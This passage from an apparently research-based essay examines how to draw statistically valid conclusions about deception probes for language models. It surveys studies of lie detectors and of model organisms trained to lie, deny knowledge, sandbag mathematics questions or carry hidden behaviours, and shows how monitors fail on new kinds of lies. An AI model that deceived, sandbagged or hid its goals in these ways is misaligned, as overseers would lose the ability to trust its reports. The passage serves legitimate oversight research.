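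In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) found two to four times as much variance around the expected value within individuals as within groups (1.4 to 2 times the standard deviation). They conclude that the social and medical sciences may overestimate the accuracy of their aggregated results, and they want researchers to test explicitly whether group and individual processes match.

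They also held that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried dispute the word "only" in a published reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. A weaker condition can be enough. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, but people start at different levels and fluctuate by different amounts from day to day. Blood pressure is not ergodic here, yet the drug's average effect is correct for every patient. The relevant question is whether the particular result carries over to individuals, which researchers can test directly.

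Some results from groups don't hold for individuals at all. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* uses brain scans and behavioural data from over 4,000 people. It reports that associations between brain activity and behaviour reversed when the researchers looked within each person instead of comparing people with each other.

Probe scores could reverse in the same way. Suppose a frozen probe reads a base model and a fine-tuned copy. In the base model, honest answers score 5, lies score 8, and 10% of answers are lies. In the copy, half of the answers are lies, and fine-tuning has lowered every score by 4, so honest answers score 1 and lies score 4. Within each model, a lie scores 3 points higher than an honest answer. But the base model averages 5.3 and the copy 2.5, so the model that lies less has the higher average.

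### Many people or many prompts

Brain researchers had few trials from each of a fair number of people, while probe researchers have thousands of prompts for each of a few models. Davatzikos and colleagues had 48 responses from each of 22 people. Cooney and colleagues tested their probe for lies on about 5,000 answers from one quantised model, and Bakker and Louizos tested transferable probes on at most six models. Studies that averaged results across people did not show whether a particular person was lying. A probe study may give a good estimate of how often the probe misjudges one model's answers, but give little idea of how the probe would do on another model.

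Such a study can therefore support a diagnosis of one answer from that model, but diagnosing the model itself, for example as having a hidden goal, requires evidence from other models.

Several objections to Semrau's scans apply almost unchanged to probes. Semrau was outside the age range that Laken had studied, and a new model may be much larger than the ones on which researchers developed a probing method. Trying different layers and thresholds until a model passes an audit is much like repeating a scan. A low average score over a thousand answers, like Laken's overall verdict, can hide a few important lies.

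The analogy also fails in other ways, most of which help people who study models. Developers can copy a model and run it repeatedly from the same saved state. Semrau was tired in one scan and had practised his answers beforehand, but a fresh copy of a model has no fatigue or memories from an earlier test. Researchers can therefore run many controlled experiments on one model, though identical copies still count as only one model.

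Researchers can also retrain a model to have the trait they are looking for and compare it with a version that lacks it, which no one can do with a defendant. This partly solves the problem that troubled Stranch, because the researchers know what they tried to train into the model, though they still have to check that the training worked. A planted trait may also look different from one that arose on its own, and Zolfaghari's control experiment showed that the training itself has its own effects on the model.

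Anyone with access to a model's weights can record every activation exactly, whereas Davatzikos and colleagues had only blood-oxygen signals averaged over cubes 16 millimetres wide. Even with complete records, a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies lying, as the scans may have picked up attention.

Human brains are similar enough in layout for researchers to map them onto a standard template, so Davatzikos and colleagues could apply a classifier trained on 21 students directly to another student. Separately trained models have no common layout, so a test across models usually has to test the recipe.

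New people are also easier to find than new models. Kozel and colleagues could recruit 31 more volunteers for a second round. Training another large model from scratch is very expensive, so probe researchers mostly rely on models companies have already released, many of which are versions of one another.

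## Why do more prompts not make up for few models?

In an invented example, a team runs one probing recipe on four models and tests each probe on 2,000 new responses from its own model, half of them deceptive. The probes classify 90%, 82%, 70% and 58% of responses correctly, for a mean of 75%. If the team treats all 8,000 results as independent, the mean has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. That margin is far too small for a claim about the recipe, because another four models could easily have given a mean ten points higher or lower.

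### Two sources of variation

Each result differs from the recipe's overall accuracy for two reasons. The recipe works better on some models than on others, and within a model the probe gets some responses right and others wrong. Let B be the variance between models and W the variance within a model. With k models and n prompts for each, the team averages over k models and kn responses, so

variance of the mean accuracy = B/k + W/(kn)

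Adding prompts increases n, which shrinks W/(kn) towards zero but leaves B/k as it was. Only more models can shrink B/k.

In the example, W is the average of p(1 − p) over the four accuracies, or 0.173. The variance of the four accuracies is 0.0196. Chance differences between responses account for W/n of that, which is less than 0.0001, so B is about 0.0195. This makes B/k 0.0049 and W/(kn) 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or 7 percentage points. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 6.99 points. If the team instead spread the same 8,000 prompts over eight models that varied as much as these four, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

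Many teams give every model the same prompts, which adds another source of error. Some prompts are hard for every probe, so an unlucky selection lowers all the accuracies together. The variance then has an extra term, P/n, where P is the variance in difficulty between prompts. Adding models does not shrink this term, so many models can't make up for few prompts either.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between models: B/(B + W). It is about 0.1 in the example. If σ² is the total variance, then B = ρσ² and W = (1 − ρ)σ², and the formula becomes

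variance of the mean accuracy = (σ²/kn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance that kn independent results would have. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

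With 2,000 prompts per model and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.1 = 200.9. The 8,000 results are therefore worth about 40 independent ones.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total results | Effective observations if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 28 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 37 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 40 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 79 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 383 |

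Four models can never be worth more than k/ρ = 40 observations, and 100 prompts for each already give 37.

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration. It implies that the recipe's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 points between models, which may be too high for some recipes. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, and the 8,000 results would provide as much information as 381 independent results.

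Researchers can estimate the correlation from their own data, as in the example, by subtracting W/n from the variance of the models' accuracies to get B, then dividing B by B + W. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to report this correlation along with the number of clusters, or groups of related results. With only four models, the estimate is very rough. If accuracies follow a bell curve across models, the 95% confidence interval for B runs from about a third of the estimated value to 14 times that value. The estimate also depends on which models are chosen. Four fine-tuned versions of one base model may resemble each other closely, and the resulting low correlation would be a poor guide to unrelated models.

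### The same mistake with words and leaves

Psychologists who study language used to make this mistake with words. Suppose they test 100 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster than verbs. If those nouns happen to be easy for reasons unrelated to grammar, nearly everyone will read them faster. Testing another 100 people will make the difference look more certain, but it may still hold only for those 40 words.

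The psychologist Herbert Clark named the mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Researchers treat the cases in a study as a fixed effect if their conclusion is only about those cases, and as a random effect if the cases are a sample from a larger population. With a random effect, variation between the cases adds to the uncertainty of the conclusion. The fallacy is to treat the words in a study as fixed while drawing conclusions about language in general.

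Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which tests allowed for variation between people, between words, or both. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate would then be wrong at least half the time when there was no real difference. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words differed little, so they could miss real effects.

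According to *The generalizability crisis*, psychologists now routinely treat people as random but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they also want to generalise about. Researchers who calculate a probe's error bars from prompts alone treat prompts as random and models as fixed. The error bars may be right for the models in the study but are too narrow for a claim about other models.

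Ecologists call a closely related mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes researchers studying how fast maple leaves decay on a lake bed. They put eight bags of leaves at one spot a metre deep and eight at one spot ten metres deep. If the two sets decay at significantly different rates, this shows that the two spots differ but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

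Concluding that depth makes the difference would be pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units when testing for an effect. Hurlbert regards the locations as the experimental units and the bags as only measuring instruments. The data are good evidence about the two locations but don't support a broader claim about depth. A probe researcher would make the same error by testing one small and one large model on thousands of prompts and concluding that probes work better on large models.

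Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experiments. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) reports that the experiments came from 156 papers published between 1960 and 1980, and that only 101 of the experiments used the kind of statistics in which the error can occur. The rate among those 101 was 48%.

### Splitting by record or by person

Pseudoreplication makes the margin of error too small but doesn't change the average. When researchers train a classifier, the same mistake can also inflate its measured accuracy.

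*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Researchers record each person ten times and train a classifier to diagnose the disease from walking speed. If they split the data by record, each person has records in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then match each test record to a person by speed and give that person's diagnosis, so it scores 100%. If the researchers split by person, the classifier has to diagnose someone new, and its accuracy drops to roughly 50%.

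The team found a similar gap in real data from smartphone motion sensors. Thirty people carried the phones during six activities, such as walking and sitting, which gave 10,299 records. When the team split the data by record, a classifier misidentified the activity about 2% of the time, even with data from only two people. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all thirty.

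Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. The median reported error was 5.6% in the 28 papers where researchers split the data by record, and 13% in those where they split it by person. The papers covered different conditions, so the choice of split may not explain the whole gap, but the smartphone data show that splitting by record can produce a gap this large.

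This problem can arise when researchers pool data from several models and then claim that their classifier works on new ones. It does not arise when they train and test a separate probe on each model. Zolfaghari's main test split the data by record, since it held out responses but never a whole fine-tuned version.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about splitting data by person, between a paper's authors and two of its reviewers. Max Little argues that if people differ greatly, leaving one out removes part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn, so its error rate may look too high. He also notes that the split can't remove a confounder. If all the healthy people in a study are younger, a classifier can score well by detecting age, even on people it has never seen.

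Saeb and colleagues reply that a diagnostic tool has to work on new patients, so researchers have to test it on new people. They say that in a small study that splits its data by record rather than by person, a classifier could appear to diagnose Parkinson's from nose length.

Both arguments apply to AI models. Holding out whole models is the right test for a claim about new models. But that test won't expose the confounder that Zolfaghari's control experiment revealed if only the dishonest models have LoRA adapters.

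### One trained model or a training procedure

Thousands of papers report results on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and many rely on the same published checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an artefact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 BERT models from scratch that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

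The researchers tested how well classifiers built on these models could tell whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was nearly the same for all 25, at 62.6% ± 1.2%. They also measured gender bias as the correlation between the classifier's bias for each occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance. This ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A team with only one of these models could have found almost no bias or a great deal of it, despite typical accuracy. An intraclass correlation estimated for one measure therefore may not hold for another.

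Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty from both models and test examples. It starts from a table with a row for each test example and a column for each model:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Separately, draw a set of test examples in the same way.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn examples and average the scores over the models.
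4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their study). The spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on the selection of models and examples.

If each model has several fine-tuned copies, the researcher averages over them within each draw so the copies don't count as extra models. To compare models before and after a treatment, the researcher draws the same models and examples for both conditions.

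One of their comparisons shows why both draws are necessary. They tried to reduce gender bias by swapping gendered pronouns in the training text. They gave the existing models extra training on this text, and they also trained 25 new models on it from scratch. The average bias was 0.256 with extra training and 0.192 with training from scratch.

| What the researchers resampled | p-value for the difference |
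|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the models would have reported a clear improvement, but in the full analysis the difference could well be due to chance. The test had only 60 occupations, so ignoring the variation between occupations was a bigger mistake here than ignoring the variation between models. Probe studies usually have many prompts and few models instead.

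Researchers could apply the method to a probing recipe by running the recipe on all 25 models and using the results as the table. That would support a claim about models trained by BERT's procedure, but not about other designs or other companies' models, because only the starting weights and data order varied. Even for a model as small as BERT, each training run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so training 25 versions of a leading model would be prohibitively expensive.

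The Multi-Bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of models. With four models, a researcher can draw only 35 different bootstrap samples of models, and the between-model part of the standard error comes out about 13% too small.

### Intervals from few models

A team that treats models as the unit can still report too narrow an interval. In the opening example, the standard error calculated from the four models' accuracies is 7 points. The usual 95% interval multiplies this by 1.96, giving 75% ± 13.7 points. That multiplier assumes the team knows the true spread between models, but an estimate from four models is often too low, so intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only about 86% of the time. The correct multiplier is 3.18, from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives 75% ± 22.3 points, or roughly 53% to 97%. This interval is for the recipe's mean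 accuracy, and a prediction interval for one new model would have to be wider.

Adding models reduces the problem but does not quickly remove it. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that standard methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters. They write that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% actually has a rate of 8–12%.

Papers on language models increasingly state their unit of analysis. Didenko and colleagues asked twenty models to choose between two defensible actions in short scenarios, to measure their cultural values. They used the scenario as the unit, which suits their question of whether these twenty models keep the same ranking when the topic, role or language changes.

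*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. After such fine-tuning, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed certain directions from the model's activations throughout training, the figure was zero. Nadaf uses the question as the unit of analysis, because several answers to one question are related.

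The 2,100 answers came from 83 questions, and the model answered eight of them 50 times per run. Nadaf's 95% interval for the 27.7% is 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers had been independent, it would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%, so the 2,100 answers gave less precision than 200 independent ones would have. Even the wider interval doesn't apply to other base models, because Nadaf states that all the measurements come from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

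Lin recommends that researchers choose the unit of analysis in advance, use corrected methods when they have few clusters, and state which models and versions a claim covers. Among the common failures, Lin lists pseudoreplication and using evidence that a tool works to support a claim about a model.

### When only one model matters

Some claims concern only the one checkpoint a company has deployed. If the company in the opening example runs only the third model, it isn't using that model as a sample of a larger group, so B drops out of the formula. The probe's accuracy on that model is 70%, with a margin of about 2 points, and the company can ignore the other three models. Prompts are the right unit for this claim, and testing more of them will shrink the margin.

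Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer in the debate over splitting by person, makes the same distinction for patients. He says researchers should average over people if a tool is meant for new patients. If it is meant to follow a patient whose history is known, they should treat that person as given and train on the person's earlier records. Saeb and colleagues add that the data should then be split by time, so that the tool is never trained on records later than the ones it is tested on. A company could likewise train a probe on a checkpoint's earlier conversations and test it on later ones.

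This answer holds only for claims about individual responses to inputs like those in the test. Even then, the response may be the wrong unit to count. Suppose the 2,000 responses come from 200 conversations, ten from each, and the correlation between responses in the same conversation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the responses give about as much information as 540 independent ones. If all the conversations were about basic science, the test could also miss a failure like the one Lampinen and colleagues found, where a classifier's scores reversed mainly for questions about the model's own consciousness.

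More responses add little support to a claim about the model as a whole. Suppose the company averages the probe's scores over thousands of responses to check whether the model has a hidden goal, and gets 3.1 with a margin of only 0.05. To interpret that average, the company has to know what averages other models get, with and without such a goal. Say that these averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centered on 2 for models without a hidden goal and 3 for models with one. A score of 3.1 is then only about 1.8 times as likely from a model with a hidden goal as from one without. Another 100,000 responses would make the 3.1 more precise but barely change that ratio. With only one model, the company can't estimate the spread between models at all, because the formula for a sample variance divides by the number of models minus one, which is zero.

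## How many models have deception probes been tested on, and how much did the results vary?

Most studies of deception probes cover one to six models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe that many later studies start from, and tested it on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes.

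Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results and tries a new method on the same four models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight earlier probes on three models. The largest study, by Cooney and colleagues, covers 31 models that lied on instruction and 13 model organisms.

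*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, offers a comparison that does not involve a probe. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned whole models to answer whether they had lied.

| Study | Subject models | Base models | Model organisms | Test material | New probe for each model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Role-play, insider trading, sandbagging and others | Only one model | AUROC above 0.96; 73.2% of role-play lies caught after a correction |
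| Liars' Bench | 4, plus organisms | 4 | Two designs | 72,863 responses in seven datasets | Yes | Near chance on most datasets |
| Boxo and colleagues | 6 | All Qwen 2.5 | 0 | About 400 arguments per model | Yes | Accuracy from about 50% to over 90% |
| Natarajan and colleagues | 1 (2 in one analysis) | 1 (2) | 0 | Ten datasets | Yes | AUROC from 0.374 to 0.984, depending on the dataset |
| Zolfaghari | 10 | 5 | 10 | 500–800 answers per organism | Yes, for each pair | AUROC of at least 0.9997, but 0.52–0.59 on reworded questions |
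| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | 31 | 31 | 0 | About 5,000 answers per model | Yes | Median balanced accuracy of 0.85 (Apollo probe) |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | 13 | 2, closely related | 13 | 100–190 questions per family of designs | Yes | Median balanced accuracy of 0.52 (Apollo probe) |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8,916 responses | Yes | Many of the eight probes failed under role-play |
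| Al Zami and colleagues | 4, plus organisms | 4 | From Liars' Bench | Liars' Bench | Yes | Better than ordinary probes on three of four models |
| Hopkins and colleagues (not a probe) | Gemma 3 family | Gemma 3 family | 0 | About 200,000 examples from eight model families | Fine-tuned models instead | AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, 0.70–0.75 on new ones |

Zolfaghari's count leaves out repeat runs of the same model with different random seeds. In every study with several models, the researchers trained a new probe for each model or pair of model organisms, so the results are evidence about methods for building probes.

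Probe results can vary with the model, the kind of lie, and whether researchers instilled the lie by prompting or by training. A study can isolate the effect of one of these only by changing it and keeping the other two fixed.

### The Apollo probe and its corrected catch rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method is usually called the Apollo probe, after their organisation, Apollo Research. It trains the probe on pairs of prompts that end with the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the". One prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest, and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Because the statement stops before it becomes true or false, the probe can't learn to recognise false statements instead.

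Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing dataset at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the scores of all the tokens in a response, then choosing a threshold that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores across all the harmless responses. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

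An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 harmless responses, 98 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 1, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 4, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 1. A probe that flags every response averaging more than 1 will flag both short responses, or 2% of the harmless responses instead of the intended 1%. Avoiding this requires a threshold of at least 4, and the probe then misses any lie that averages 3.

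The correction doesn't affect AUROC, but it means the best-known catch rate for a deception probe, measured on the study's only model, was more than 20 percentage points too high.

### Differences between models

Cooney and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much a recipe's accuracy varies from model to model. They took trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for reasons ranging from pressure to direct instruction. They tuned details such as the layer separately for each model, using other questions and prompts of the same type, so the recipe requires labelled lies from every new model.

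Across the 32 models the paper lists, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3 4B to 0.95 on three models, with a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the roughly 5,000 answers from each model were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. The paper's main analysis covers 31 of the models because one has no capability score.

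These figures imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.04. At that level, 5,000 answers from one model provide about as much evidence as 25 independent answers on how well the recipe works in general. The true number may be even lower, because 23 of the 32 models come from three developers and may resemble one another.

The results vary partly with model capability. All four detectors Cooney and colleagues tested tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Boxo and colleagues found a similar trend with model size. Their probes were near chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy exceeded 90%.

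However, each model in Boxo and colleagues' study wrote its own test arguments for right and wrong answers. Larger models were better at this. An automated judge classed 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but the remaining ones may still have been easier to classify when a larger model wrote them. Larger models may therefore have clearer internal signals of deception, or just produce clearer examples of it.

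Models of the same size can also differ a lot. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.84 on the closely related Qwen 3.6 27B. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the training prompts with a more varied set from Natarajan and colleagues, the probe scored 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 and 0.92 on Qwen 3.6. The median across all models barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81. A team that tested both sets on only one of these two models would have chosen the set that did worse on the other.

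Which models are difficult also depends on the detector. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on Gemma 4 31B, one of its three best results. Cooney and colleagues' own method, the Did-You-Lie probe, scored 0.68 on the same model, which tied for its worst result. This probe reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied.

Al Zami and colleagues tested one method of building a deception probe on four models, and it failed on one. They asked each model to play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted its average activation in the honest roles from its average in the deceptive ones. At each model's middle layer, the resulting direction outperformed probes trained on a single dataset at ranking lies for Llama, Gemma and Mistral. It failed on Qwen, even after the researchers found role-play questions that kept Qwen in character much more often.

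Some of the differences may come from the test rather than the probe. Smith and colleagues warn that an evaluation suited to one model may not suit another. They tried an early version of a Liars' Bench test in which the model answers a dangerous question with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then told the user that the answer was deliberately unhelpful. This counts as deception under the test, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit it.

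### Differences between kinds of lie

The kind of lie can affect a probe's score more than the model does. When Natarajan and colleagues tested the Apollo probe's original prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. This spread is more than twice that between Cooney and colleagues' models, though the comparison is rough because AUROC and balanced accuracy are different measures.

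Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain the information, but a probe trained on other material often failed to detect it. Natarajan and colleagues tried prompts aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment. Using the best prompt for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. They picked those prompts after seeing the results, so a monitor would probably do worse if its designers didn't know in advance which lies to expect.

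In Liars' Bench, the hardest lies for probes are denials of knowledge, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question although it has shown that it does. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than these lies. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge, without using the model's activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

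A probe could therefore do well on this dataset by detecting the wording of a denial. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies from Llama, all worded identically. At the middle layer, their role-play directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did. They also built a direction from the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

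von Klinski and colleagues studied what probes detect instead of lies. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, then checked whether probes flagged the false statements. Many didn't, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

The researchers then built three tests in which true answers had a feature that usually goes with false ones. In one, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer followed this rule. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer. In another, the true answer was one the model was unlikely to give, and in the third, it contradicted the beliefs of the model's character. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on data that included correct answers that broke an instruction, passed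 all three.

More flexible detectors also do worse on types of lies they weren't trained on, so the failure isn't unique to linear probes. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect them, using half of the types for training. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Larger models that were simply asked whether the AI had lied often did better than the fine-tuned detectors.

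Zolfaghari tested probes on honest and dishonest versions of five models. Rewording the original questions lowered AUROC from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five, so probes can fail even when the topic stays the same. The models differed more when the probes were tested on exam questions on other subjects. Four stayed above 0.99, but the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, dropped to 0.91. Pythia's training also used a lower learning rate, shorter texts and fewer examples than most of the others, so the model itself may not be the reason for the drop.

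*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes have had AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but collapsed when the data changed. It studies why in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and concludes that the signs of deception are spread over many weak features rather than a few simple directions.

Differences in label quality may exaggerate the variation between kinds of lie. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when another model checked them with full information. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check one Liars' Bench dataset of wrong answers to dangerous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest responses. The checker can be wrong too, but a good probe would score poorly if a third of the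 responses labelled as lies were actually honest.

### Whether model organisms lie at all

Researchers choose how a model organism behaves, but that may not solve the labelling problem. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily shape what a model believes. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model might know the right answer and want to mislead Alice, it might have learned a reflex without any intent to mislead, or it might have come to believe that the answer is different for Alice.

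A probe may fail on such a model because there was no lie to detect, or succeed because it detected the reflex. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest versions know the correct answers, so the probes' near-perfect AUROC on them is not evidence that probes can detect lies in this stricter sense.

Training a belief into the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Researchers can fine-tune a model on many documents that treat a false statement as fact, but the model doesn't always come to believe it, especially if the statement is implausible. They still have to check whether it does, which gets harder as models get better at hiding their beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that influence other behaviour, so that there is evidence of the belief without asking about it.

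Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The evidence was strongest for a family trained to believe that the user has a particular gender and to deny knowing it. Even in that family, one organism trained to believe that the user was female assumed a male user in 23% of new situations.

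The choice of base model may be part of the problem. Many model organisms are built from Llama 3.3 70B, which seems to be poor at reporting on itself. In 17.5–20% of its answers, the ordinary version of Llama falsely confessed to hidden behaviours such as inventing citations. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of answers.

*Rift* (2026) compares two models that give the same wrong answers. One knows the truth and lies when it encounters a trigger, while the other learned only the wrong answers. A detector that responds equally to both has detected the error or the training, not the lie. The paper reports an internal difference between the two models.

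### Organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built new organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. There were seven designs:

- Four came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, and included one that invents academic citations.
- Two believed that the user was male or female and denied knowing it.
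- One deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

Seven designs on two base models would make 14 organisms, but one lied too inconsistently to use, which left 13.

To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 relevant questions and to some trivia questions. Another model made small edits to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

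They checked for beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models to write such reasoning, so the models could have been imitating it without holding the belief. They therefore also tested the gender and mathematics organisms on new tasks that called for the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

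The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. A model can often answer correctly without using the belief, so a perfect score isn't necessary. This evidence is stronger than for most earlier organisms, but it covers only three of the seven designs.

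### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for every organism, but all three detectors that don't read the chain of thought still did much worse on the organisms than on prompted lies. The third of these, the unrelated-questions classifier, measures how strongly the model favours yes over no when asked 50 questions unconnected to the lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies (median) | Balanced accuracy, trained lies (median) | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
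|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, but with a threshold set on answers to ordinary instructions, its balanced accuracy was barely above chance.

The organisms lied about their own behaviour and what they knew about the user, while the prompted models lied about trivia. Because the lies were different, the table can't show whether training made them harder to detect. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the type of lie, the researchers gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts behind the gender organisms. It then told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

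On these prompted lies, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51. Both were already at or near chance, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the gender organisms. The same drop in accuracy can therefore have different causes for different detectors. This control covered only one base model and one family of lies, so the drops on other organisms may have a different explanation.

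A fourth detector did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. It was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole transcript except the system prompt and judged whether the subject model had lied. But the transcript included the chain of thought, and the researchers had kept only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which removed the cases this detector was most likely to get wrong.

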